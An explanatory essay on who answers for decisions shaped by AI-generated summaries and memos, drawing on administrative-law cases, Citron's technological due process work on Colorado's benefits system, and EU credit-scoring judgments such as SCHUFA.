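# Accountability and human oversight when AI-generated text shapes decisions: approval, veto and audit

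## How generated text enters a decision, and who can stop it

Accountability for AI-generated text concerns who answers for a decision when software has written some of the words behind it. Government offices, companies and charities make many decisions through documents, such as file summaries, memos and letters giving reasons. Software now drafts many of these documents, and the person who signs one may have written none of it and read little of the file. Courts, regulators and scholars disagree about what that person's approval means.

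For example, a small museum might have a three-year public grant. Each year it sends the funding agency a forty-page progress report, and the agency decides whether to release the next instalment. Software condenses the report to one page. A programme officer uses the summary in a memo that recommends stopping the funding, the agency's director signs the memo, and software drafts the letter telling the museum why. Apart from the software, this is an ordinary way to make a grant decision. At the US National Science Foundation, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a programme officer consults outside experts and makes a recommendation, and a division director generally makes the final decision.

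### The software and the law's names for it

The museum's summary comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text which word fragments tend to follow which. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes how the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is partly random, the same report can yield different summaries on different runs. The resulting text is plausible, but nobody has checked it yet, and its errors, which can include invented sources and figures, are hard to spot.

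An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or organisation, or produces output that someone else uses to make one. Governments differ on how much software of the second kind to include. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a generated summary if an officer sees it while deciding, even when the officer makes the final choice.

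California's definition is narrower. Its statute (Justia's *2024 California Code*, 2024) covers only systems that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that materially affects natural persons. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) reports that four of the 182 state agencies surveyed listed a total of eight systems. One test was whether the output was simple and drove an immediate decision, or was more complex and fed into a longer review. The state's Department of Finance first listed a tool for analysing legislative bills, then withdrew it on the grounds that it materially affected no natural person and produced no simplified output. A page of prose that an officer reads alongside other papers might fall outside California's definition for the same reason, though it would fall within Canada's.

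### Powers over a decision

An approval right is the power to perform an act required for a decision to take effect, which in the museum's case is the director's signature. A veto is the power to stop a decision that someone else has proposed or approved. The agency's lawyer might hold a veto without having the power to award grants. Escalation sends a case to someone with more authority when it meets a stated condition. For instance, a rule might require the board to see any grant above $100,000. A delegation of authority is a document in which the holder of a power lets someone else use it, usually within limits. The director may be able to sign only because the board delegated that power.

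Override means replacing a system's output with a different result in a particular case. The programme officer overrides the software if she reads the museum's report, finds the summary wrong and recommends renewal. California's prisons use a tool called COMPAS to assess what help a prisoner needs, and a counsellor who thinks the score misdescribes the person can adjust the risk level by hand. But staff cannot change the automated scores from the California Static Risk Assessment, which the same prisons use to predict from age, sex and criminal history whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release. A prisoner who disputes a score must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal history, and prisoners with the highest score cannot enter the state's community re-entry programmes, according to the California Department of Technology.

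Approval can also apply to a whole system. Canada's directive, in the version before its June 2025 amendment, sorted systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. At the lower two levels, software could decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a human had to make the final decision. Those systems also needed approval before they could run, from the department's deputy head at the third level and from the Treasury Board at the fourth.

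In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They argue that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their choices, organisations survive partly by having some people propose and carry out decisions and others ratify and monitor them. They were writing about private organisations such as corporations, partnerships and nonprofits, but in the museum's agency, too, an officer proposes and a director ratifies. The director's ratification is an effective check only if the director has information besides the officer's material. If both read only the same generated summary, a mistake in it passes through both steps.

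### Three jobs a text can do

Generated text can inform a decision, state it, or assign authority over later decisions. These uses fail in different ways, so one check will not catch all the failures.

Summaries and memos inform decisions, and courts accepted long ago that senior officials cannot read everything. In 1986 the High Court of Australia considered a minister's reliance on his department in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*. A minister may rely on a departmental summary that leaves out trivial details, but not on one that omits a material fact he is bound to consider. This minister lost because he had not taken into account a mining company's later submissions. The rule concerns omissions, which are also the hardest errors for a reader to notice. The museum's director can check a doubtful sentence against the report, but nothing on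 the page prompts her to look for a missing one.

A 2024 case before the High Court of Australia concerned a minister who had personally refused to restore a person's visa after reading only a submission and a draft statement of reasons, both prepared by the department. The parties disputed whether the minister had to read the person's own representations, and whether the department's summary of them was adequate and accurate.

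A letter may state a decision, with reasons, that nobody has actually made. The Federal Court of Australia considered this problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed about A$1.1 million in tax, including some A$300,000 in interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept about A$839,000 as full settlement. According to *‘It is a bad look’*, an article in the *eJournal of Tax Research*, the letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name printed in the signature block. In May 2016 the office made a fresh decision on the interest, and Pintarich argued that it had already used up its power to decide.

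The taxpayer lost both at first instance and on appeal. The first judge found no evidence that the authorised officer had gone through the deliberation a decision requires, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). A majority of the appeal court agreed that the letter was not a decision. The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer generated letters and the law* (2019) summarises the majority's reason as the lack of any mental decision behind the computer-generated letter. Justice Kerr dissented in the taxpayer's favour, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) thought the question of whether a decision existed was intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

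The majority's view that an agency should not lose a power belonging to a particular officer because software printed the wrong paragraph has some merit. But the burden falls on the recipient, who cannot tell from the letter whether anyone decided anything. A museum that hires staff in reliance on a renewal letter is in the same position.

Rules, board resolutions and delegations assign authority. Suppose the agency's board asks a language model to draft a resolution letting programme officers end any grant below $50,000 without the director. The resolution names no individual grantee, but one loosely drafted clause could remove the need for the director's signature in hundreds of later cases. Oversight rules built around individual cases can miss such a document. The Government of Canada's guide excludes systems that support policy decisions from the directive, though it encourages departments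 to comply voluntarily. The directive does cover systems that summarise an individual client's file.

### What a fair procedure requires

Procedural due process is the duty to give people notice, reasons and a fair chance to object before taking away something they are entitled to. The standard American example is the Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City residents challenged how officials cut off their welfare payments.

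The city's procedure was already fairly careful on paper. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility had to discuss it with the recipient first. If the doubts remained, the caseworker recommended ending the payments to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could include a written statement. If that official upheld the finding, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

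Although the Court found no constitutional fault in the letter, it objected that recipients could never appear before the official who made the final decision. Many could not write an effective statement, and the caseworker, who had usually gathered the facts against them, could not be relied on to speak for them. So the Court required a hearing before payments stopped, at which recipients could speak, challenge adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one. It also required an impartial decision-maker, who could have had some earlier involvement in the case but no part in making the determination under review.

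Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, and that weighing interests case by case would make future rulings impossible to predict. The majority conceded that the state would probably never recover some of the money. It held that the recipient's need for uninterrupted support outweighed the expense, since a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on during the dispute. That reasoning limits the ruling's reach, because the Court distinguished welfare recipients from government contractors and others who can wait for a later hearing. A museum would probably belong to the second group.

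*Goldberg* also requires a decision to rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. The decider shows this by stating reasons and pointing to the evidence relied on. The statement can be short; the Court left full records and opinions to the later hearing, where they help judges review the case. A reviewing judge was not in the room and has to work from what the decider wrote. If software wrote the museum's letter after the director had signed, using a memo she had skimmed, the reasons in it may be clear and legally sound but still be poor evidence of why she signed.

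### Whose name, and whose choice

Formal authority belongs to the person whose name is on the document. Actual control belongs to whoever's choice settled the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of how the two come apart, using "real authority" for actual control. A superior and a subordinate must choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. By spending effort, the superior learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed superior with an informed subordinate accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse and their interests overlap to some degree. If B is the value of her favourite project and α the fraction of B that she can expect from his, her expected payoff is

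EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort.

The middle term, (1 − E)e, is the probability of a rubber stamp. Say the director has time to master one file in ten and her officer masters eight in ten. She signs every approval, but her own judgment settles 10 per cent of the cases and the officer's settles 72 per cent. In the remaining 18 per cent neither knows enough, and nothing goes ahead. More files, or less time for each, lower E further. Deferring is the director's best move given what she knows, so this can happen even if she isn't lazy.

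That defence of the rubber stamp assumes that a subordinate who knows nothing prefers to admit it, because some projects would hurt him too. There is no such assurance with software. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LAAF* that language models sometimes hedge or decline to answer, but find no reliable link between how an answer sounds and whether anything supports it. In the museum's agency, the 18 per cent of files that nobody understood can now arrive with a fluent memo attached. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes a signature even more likely.

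Organisations do try to return control to the office that formally holds it. According to AIP, a US executive order on grantmaking lets agencies take advice from peer reviewers but does not allow their recommendations to be "ministerially ratified, routinely deferred to, or otherwise treated as de facto binding". Fourie and colleagues propose that a named person should answer for every decision to which a language model contributes. Naming someone settles who takes the blame but does not give that person the time to read the report. Much of the control may also lie with whoever wrote the instruction to the software, since asking for a museum's weaknesses first can give a different impression of the museum than asking for its achievements first.

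### Four questions

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often mention human oversight without saying who reviews, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule. We can establish those details in a particular case by asking four questions.

*Who wrote the text?* The answer includes the software, but also the person who gave it instructions and anyone who edited the result.

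*Who approved it?* This means the person whose act gave the decision effect, and it matters what that person had read by then.

Someone with a veto or an override had little chance of stopping a decision if they learned of the case after the letter had gone out.

If the agency kept the summary, the instructions and the dated drafts with the museum's forty pages, an outsider could find the omitted fact and see who had the chance to notice the omission.

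## Colorado's benefits software and Citron's technological due process

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System, software that decided who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other welfare payments, and how much each person should get. Danielle Citron's law review article *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. The article uses Colorado's problems, among other examples, to argue that American procedural law breaks down when software decides cases.

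### Nine hundred wrong rules

Systems like Colorado's consist mainly of decision tables, which hold the policy rewritten as computer code, and a "rules engine", which applies the tables to the facts of a case. State employees wrote Colorado's tables, and a contractor called EDS built the engine. A county eligibility worker typed in what an applicant had said, and the program recommended a result. The worker then reviewed it and issued the final decision, so formally a person approved every case.

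Many of the tables did not match the law. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no federal or state law imposed. Another denied benefits to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The software stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, against Colorado law, and left out phone bills, which federal rules required it to count as a household expense. Some mistakes gave benefits to ineligible people, such as college students who got food stamps without working the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

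Citron reports hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 per cent. One family received seventy-one conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. The federal government sought more than $10 million from the state for overpaid food stamps.

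Citron's count of nine hundred covers only faults that somebody noticed and fixed. She asked the state for the decision tables but received only its notes of corrections to them. The count also gives a rule that hurt ten people the same weight as one that hurt ten thousand. She calls Colorado a worst case, but thinks a system with milder faults could be more dangerous because people might not look for them.

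Staff in Colorado noticed the errors, but repairs came slowly. The cancer rule stayed in the system for nearly two years after a newspaper reported it. Meanwhile, officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and workers entered fictitious data to get around the errors. This let workers override the software, but it put false facts in the case file, and anyone who checks the file later will have trouble telling which facts are real.

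### Rules and cases in one operation

Twentieth-century American law divided most agency decisions into two kinds. Adjudication applies the law to a particular person, who has a right to notice and a hearing. Rulemaking sets policy for large numbers of people without individual hearings.

Two Supreme Court tax cases distinguish decisions about individuals from general rules. In *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908), the Court held that due process protected property owners facing a special tax that turned on their own situations. *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) concerned an across-the-board tax, and Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in adopting it. Congress later created a substitute for the hearing. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and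 respond to them when it issues the final version, so people who cannot contest the rule at their own hearings have at least had a chance to comment on it.

Citron argues that Colorado's software made rules and decided cases at the same time, without the safeguards of either process. She imagines a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who has lost her apartment, spent two weeks at her sister's and now lives on the street. Federal law can treat people as homeless even while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, if the stay lasts under ninety days, and homeless people may qualify for more food stamps. After a benefits worker enters the facts and answers whether the woman is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for, the program classifies her as not homeless.

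The worker may have misunderstood the woman's stay with her sister, a factual mistake that a hearing could correct. Or the code may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives, which would be a new rule that the public never saw. The woman cannot find out which happened, so she cannot tell which procedure the state owed her.

Programmers changed policy because computer languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones, few programmers know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, but with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Nobody elected or appointed the programmer to make that choice, and the agency head, who answers to elected officials, cannot see that anyone has made it. Citron describes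 this as delegating lawmaking power to people with neither the authority nor the expertise to make policy. Keeping the work in-house would not solve the problem, since Colorado's own employees wrote its tables.

Citron argues that a programming mistake can count as a rule even if nobody meant to make policy, because courts look at what an agency does. A federal appeals court once found that an agency had adopted a rule because it had followed a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. The comparison is imperfect because that agency had stated its policy, while nobody in Colorado seems to have chosen an asset test for cancer patients. Citron accepts that an agency should correct plain mistakes, such as code that contradicts a statute, without a public consultation. She would require full rulemaking for interpretations that stray too far from the official policy, and thinks the "beggar"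 question may be one.

### Why a hearing was not enough

People who lost benefits could still appeal, and *Goldberg v. Kelly* entitled them to a hearing before payments stopped. But the system often reported only "Eligibility Denied", without giving a reason. Its designers had chosen not to include an audit trail, so staff could not trace which facts and rules had led to a result. The program also stored workers' conclusions without the details of what applicants had told them.

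Citron expects automation bias to lead hearing officers to favour the computer's decision. Courts disqualify hearing officers for having a personal connection with a party, but not for trusting a machine. She expects the same bias among the eligibility workers, and sees little meaningful difference between a program that decides by itself and one whose recommendations a person finalises. She and Frank Pasquale addressed a similar problem in credit scoring in 2014.

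This is the weakest step in the argument. The research she cites covers automated systems in general and settings such as aviation, and she reports no experiment on hearing officers. Colorado's fictitious data also suggest that at least some errors got through instead because workers distrusted the program and had no proper way to overrule it.

An expert could read the code and show the hearing officer the error, but the government would probably refuse to pay for one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court deciding whether to require an extra safeguard weighs the person's interest, the likely gain in accuracy and the cost to the government. An expert's fee looks out of proportion to one family's food stamps. Citron answers that this comparison leaves out most of the benefit, because correcting the software is a one-time expense that helps everyone whose case follows, while a fuller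 traditional hearing costs money in every case.

Suppose an expert charges $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would wrongly cost 5,000 people $400 each. For a single claimant, the expected gain is $40 (0.1 × $400), and no court would order the inquiry. Across all 5,000 claimants, the expected gain is $200,000 (0.1 × 5,000 × $400), four times the fee.

### Citron's remedies

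"Technological due process" is Citron's name for a set of safeguards to replace the ones that software had disabled. Each answers a particular failure.

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody can trace how the system reached a result | An audit trail showing the facts, who recorded them, and the rule applied in each small decision along the way |
| Hearing officers assume the computer is right | Training on automation bias |
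| Officers adopt a result without examining it | Detailed written reasons that identify the computer-generated facts or findings they relied on |
| Code departs from the law unnoticed | Tests on invented cases with known answers, before launch, during rollout and whenever policy changes |
| The public cannot see the rules in force | Publication of the source code, and boards through which the public can comment on design and testing |
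| Software applies a fixed rule where the law calls for judgment | A limit on automating decisions that need discretion |

Better testing would probably have helped Colorado most. The state piloted the system for only twenty days in a few counties before using it statewide, and EDS had not checked the encoded policy for mistakes. Even a few test cases can reveal errors. A 2007 audit of a similar system in Texas found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six cases. Contractors trying to submit the lowest bid tend to leave testing out, so Citron proposes that federal purchasing rules require it.

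Publishing the code meets more resistance. Companies that build these systems may be able to claim their code as a trade secret. Texas refused to release material about its system, saying this would expose confidential client information. Citron points out that the part of the code that holds the rules contains no personal details. Even published code would be of little use to a claimant without an expert to read it.

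Citron bases her limit on automation on a distinction between rules and standards. A fifty-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, because it settles the outcome in advance; a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because it leaves the outcome to someone's judgment. Citron argues that software can apply only rules, so an agency that automates has chosen to govern by rules. She thinks that is often a good choice, such as when consistency matters more than flexibility, or when officials' prejudices are a bigger danger than their trust in computers. She would not automate a decision when the law says that an official "may" act, or lets people plead extenuating circumstances.

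### A language model has no decision table

Citron was writing about programs that determine in advance the outcome for a given set of facts, whereas a language model can produce different outputs from the same facts each time it is run.

Citron's argument is in some ways easier to apply to a language model. An agency can give the model the food stamp rule in English, exceptions included, so nobody has to simplify it to fit a programming language. The closest equivalent to a decision table is the standing instruction that accompanies every case, which a member of the public could read without hiring an expert. If that instruction tells the model to treat anyone staying with relatives as housed, someone has made a general rule without consulting the public, and her objection applies in full.

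But the instruction does not settle what the model will write, and the model might apply an exception in one case and miss it in the next. A consistent tendency could still amount to a rule if courts look at what the agency does. If the model misclassified 292 of 300 homeless applicants in the same way, the pattern would be clear. An error that occurs at random in six of the 300 more closely resembles a clerk's carelessness, and the person affected needs a good hearing more than a chance to comment on policy. Citron's central argument, about the merging of rules and cases, therefore covers only some of what can go wrong with generated text.

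Random errors are also harder to test for. Any test case that triggered Colorado's cancer rule would have revealed the error. Suppose instead that a model omits a material fact from 2 per cent of its summaries of a particular file. The chance that the omission does not appear in *n* independent runs is 0.98ⁿ, so a tester needs about 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs test only one file, and the tester has to repeat them when the supplier changes the model.

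The cost-benefit argument weakens for the same reason. An improved instruction applies to every later case, as corrected code does, but nobody can be sure it has fixed the fault. Someone still has to check each file for random omissions, which brings back the recurring cost that Citron thought software had removed.

An audit trail would still help if the agency kept the instruction, drafts and source documents together and recorded the model version. Citron wanted the trail to include the rule applied at each step, but the agency cannot log this because the model does not follow a list of coded rules. Asking the model to explain its output produces more generated text, which may not describe how the model produced the first text.

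Language models weaken Citron's requirement of written reasons more than her other safeguards. She expected officers to evaluate a computer's output more carefully if they had to explain why they relied on it. But an officer who uses a language model can have it write the explanation too, and the agency then has reasons that nobody thought through. Training officers about automation bias may help, but the agency would also need some assurance that the officers' reasons were their own.

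Language models remove a technical reason for Citron's limit on automating discretion. Older software could not weigh extenuating circumstances its programmers had not anticipated, so it made practical sense to leave such decisions to people. A language model can write a plausible paragraph weighing them. The legal reason still holds, because a statute that gives a choice to an official requires the official to choose, but agencies are now more tempted to ignore that requirement.

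### The case for giving agencies power

Citron later came to think that restoring lost procedures would not be enough. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) ask whether an agency that automates still deserves its powers. The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. Courts have let Congress hand much of that power to agencies on the theory that agencies can develop expertise and respond flexibly to a complicated world in ways a legislature cannot. If an agency moves its decisions into software that its officials can neither explain nor adjust, it gives up the qualities that justified giving it that power, and Congress could instead hire the software company itself.

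Calo and Citron object that nobody was exercising judgment or giving reasons with the systems they studied. This differs from the usual complaint about outsourcing, which is that a private contractor may be hard to supervise. A contractor who knows the subject can still do both.

Their fullest example comes from Arkansas, where the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm in 2016, in place of nurses' assessments, to determine how much home care disabled people needed. The lawyer Kevin De Liban sued on behalf of residents whose care hours the new system had cut by an average of 43 per cent. The algorithm treated an amputee as having no foot problems. At trial De Liban asked the algorithm's author to check one woman's case by hand, and the author found a mistake that nobody at the agency had caught.

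A federal judge barred the agency from automating these decisions until it could explain the reasons for them. A state judge later stopped the system because the agency had not told the public during rulemaking that software would replace human decision-makers. The two rulings correspond to the two halves of Citron's 2008 argument, and De Liban told Calo and Citron that he had relied on her article when drafting his complaint. The rulings also suggest that existing law could deal with the problem once somebody sued, although exposing an error in one woman's case took hundreds of hours of legal work.

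Other scholars see less of a threat to delegation. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that machine learning could satisfy the constitutional requirement that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, because such a system always needs a stated goal and has no interests of its own to pursue. Calo and Citron (2020), in a working draft of *The Automated Administrative State*, replied that this confuses the test with its purpose, because a system can have a goal and still lack the expertise and discretion for which Congress turned to an agency. Coglianese has since suggested that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do.

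Calo and Citron concede that their examples come from lawsuits, which probably attract the worst systems, and mostly involve American state agencies, though they mention similar problems with Australian welfare. They also concede that officials could in principle learn how their systems work and keep the power to change them. This narrows their criticism considerably. Arkansas had nurses who could judge what care a person needed, and it failed by replacing their judgment with a system that no one at the agency could check.

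They also do not want to abolish agencies or keep them from using software. They blame legislatures for pushing agencies towards automation by underfunding them. They propose that an agency buy a tool only if the tool strengthens the agency's claim to be better placed than the legislature to govern. A tool that simulates a policy's effects before the agency adopts it might qualify, since officials would still need to know the field and make the final choice. They admit that the line is hard to draw, because automating dull work can also free staff to give people individual attention.

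The same difficulty arises with generated text. If a benefits specialist works out her reasons and has a model tidy the wording, the decision still rests on her expertise. But an agency whose staff sign reasons they could neither have written nor checked is in much the same position as the Arkansas agency.

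## Credit scores: when a recommendation counts as the decision

Colorado's software and the workers who used it belonged to the same welfare system, but credit scoring involves two organisations. A credit bureau calculates a score for each consumer, and a lender uses it to decide on a loan. A refused borrower who asks why may hear from the lender that her score was too low, and from the bureau that it did not make the decision.

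Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extended Citron's concept of technological due process to credit scores. They accept that the US Constitution's due process clause does not bind credit bureaus, because they are private, but argue that its values should still guide oversight, since a score can affect whether someone gets a mortgage, a job or insurance.

### Three faults in the score

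FICO, the firm that introduced a three-digit credit score in 1956, rates people from 300 to 850. Citron and Pasquale find such scores opaque and arbitrary, and think they disadvantage women and minorities.

Americans may inspect and correct their credit histories, but they cannot see how bureaus turn a history into a score, because bureaus treat the method as a trade secret. A 2003 law requires bureaus to disclose four "key factors", in phrases such as "too many revolving accounts", which people with high scores also receive. Bureaus need not say how much each factor counted. A borrower therefore cannot tell whether using 15 per cent of her credit limit is better than using 25 per cent, or whether paying off a debt that is sixty days late will raise her score.

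Citron and Pasquale argue that credit scores are arbitrary, citing a study of 500,000 files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main bureaus. They also describe a homeowner who reportedly lost 40 points after asking for proof of who owned his mortgage. The study is better evidence than this single anecdote, but some of the gaps may arise because lenders do not all report to every bureau, so the bureaus hold different records of the same person. Either way, a loan can depend on which bureau the lender asks.

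A formula can also disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. If it marks down migratory work, and most migratory workers belong to racial minorities, those minorities will find it harder to borrow. The data can also reflect past discrimination, since people left short of money by prejudice are more likely to pay bills late, and the formula treats late payment as neutral evidence of unreliability. The insurer Allstate agreed to a multi-million-dollar settlement over claims that its credit scoring had discriminated against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. It also let the plaintiffs' experts criticise its future models. A settlement is weaker evidence of discrimination than a judgment, and Citron and Pasquale concede that outsiders cannot test properly for bias without the code.

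### Testing, notice and a score to experiment with

Citron and Pasquale want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to see the data, source code and programmers' notes behind scoring systems. Its technologists would run invented cases through each system to look for bias and arbitrary results, then publish an assessment. The FTC already had some power to do this. In 2008 it acted against CompuCredit, a credit card company whose undisclosed model penalised customers for using their cards to pay for things like personal counselling. For scores used in employment, insurance and health care, Citron and Pasquale would also require licences and audits.

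One proposal is an audit trail that records the correlations and inferences behind each score, so that people can find and challenge any that are mistaken. If the formula has to stay secret, a neutral expert could examine the record in confidence.

They would also let people experiment with their own scores. They imagine a woman with a bill thirty days overdue, who can pay it now with a very expensive payday loan or work overtime and pay it in forty days. She might take the loan if letting the bill reach sixty days would lower her score by 100 points, but probably not if the drop would be only five. A bureau that keeps revising its formula cannot promise what next month's score will be, but it could run her choices through old versions of the formula and show the effect on three past dates. Canada already offered would-be immigrants a similar tool, an online test where they could enter different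 facts about themselves and see whether they were likely to qualify.

Bureaus object that people would game a published formula. Citron and Pasquale partly agree: if everyone learned that four credit accounts was the ideal number, desperate borrowers would arrange to have four, and the number would become less predictive. But they think most signs of good credit are expensive to fake. The risk of gaming is also no reason to keep the formula from a regulator or an expert bound to confidentiality.

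### Zarsky's response

Citron and Pasquale drew on work by the law professor Tal Zarsky, who had argued that telling the public which datasets a predictive system uses carries little social risk. They argued that the formulas should be public too, because secret scoring threatens human dignity.

Zarsky replied in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014), calling for a more exact account of what makes scoring discriminatory and why that is wrong. "Discrimination" can cover quite different conduct. A lender might pick a variable in order to exclude a minority, train its formula on records that reflect old prejudice, or use a variable that predicts default accurately but is more common in one group. Hardly anyone defends deliberate exclusion, and better data might correct the prejudiced records. The third case is harder, because removing an accurate variable makes the predictions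 worse and may raise costs for other borrowers.

Pasquale and Citron replied in *Promoting Innovation While Preventing Discrimination* (2014) that discrimination was only one of several reasons for their criticism, and that existing legal doctrine might not address the others. This defends their procedural proposals well, since a person with a wrong score needs notice and a chance to object whatever her race. But an FTC tester who found an accurate variable with uneven effects would still need a standard for deciding whether to allow it.

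### The score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

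After the credit agency SCHUFA sent a lender in Germany negative information about a woman whom the courts call OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order more disclosure. OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

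SCHUFA's argument is somewhat plausible, since it was not the lender and a bank was free to ignore the score. But if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the calculation of the score, and the refusal might also fall outside the article if a bank employee signed it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU applied the article's three conditions to a credit score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated score. Software had produced the score, so the processing was automated. To establish a significant effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision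 when a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

The court also worried about a gap in legal protection. If SCHUFA's score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that people can demand about automated decisions. The bank might have to provide that information, but it generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court held that Article 22 prohibited scoring like SCHUFA's unless an exception applied. It left the German court to decide whether German law provided one, so it did not itself find SCHUFA's scoring unlawful.

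The score counts as a decision here because of a factual finding about how banks behave, as the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The same score could therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that follows it automatically, but ordinary information when it goes to a bank that looks closely at payslips. An agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with, and the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The narrower reading would be easier to apply, but it would let two companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

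### An explanation the customer can use

The next case concerned what a person can find out when Article 22 applies. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too poor. When CK asked how the rating was reached, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

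An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the values the company had assigned to her and a list of other scores for comparison. The CJEU instead held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An algorithm alone is too hard to understand to count as an explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Citron and Pasquale wanted interactive models to do.

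A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Citron and Pasquale proposed a neutral expert for a similar role.

### A memo that an official nearly always follows

Neither judgment involved AI-generated text, so applying them to a memo is an inference. The museum in the earlier example could not rely on Article 22, which protects only natural persons. Suppose instead that a public agency in the EU awards fellowships to individual researchers. A language model reads each application and drafts a memo for an official. When the memo recommends refusal, the official refuses in 97 cases out of 100.

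A memo that judges an applicant's reliability or prospects evaluates her much as a credit score does. If nobody contributes to the memo before the official sees it, and losing a fellowship affects her significantly enough, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the memo is itself an automated decision, even if the official signs it. The case is weaker if an officer has checked the memo against the application and rewritten it. It is also weaker for a summary that recommends nothing, though a summary that left out the applicant's best work could determine the result just as much. Cosmetic edits should make no difference, because otherwise the article would be very easy to avoid.

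Two differences from SCHUFA would help the agency. In SCHUFA, the bank could not see how the credit agency had reached its score, whereas here the official has the application and can check the memo against it. The gap in protection is also smaller, because a single agency holds the memo and makes the final decision, so it cannot send the applicant elsewhere for an explanation.

The 97 per cent figure also proves less than it seems to. Suppose every application has a correct answer, the model finds it 95 per cent of the time, and an official who never looks at the memo does equally well. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in

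0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905,

or about 90 per cent of cases, without the official relying on the memo at all. An official who signs everything agrees every time. The large difference between them is in the cases where the memo is wrong: the independent official gets 95 per cent of those right, and the one who signs everything gets none. A court that wants to know how strongly an official draws on generated memos would learn more from a few dozen bad ones than from the overall rate of agreement.

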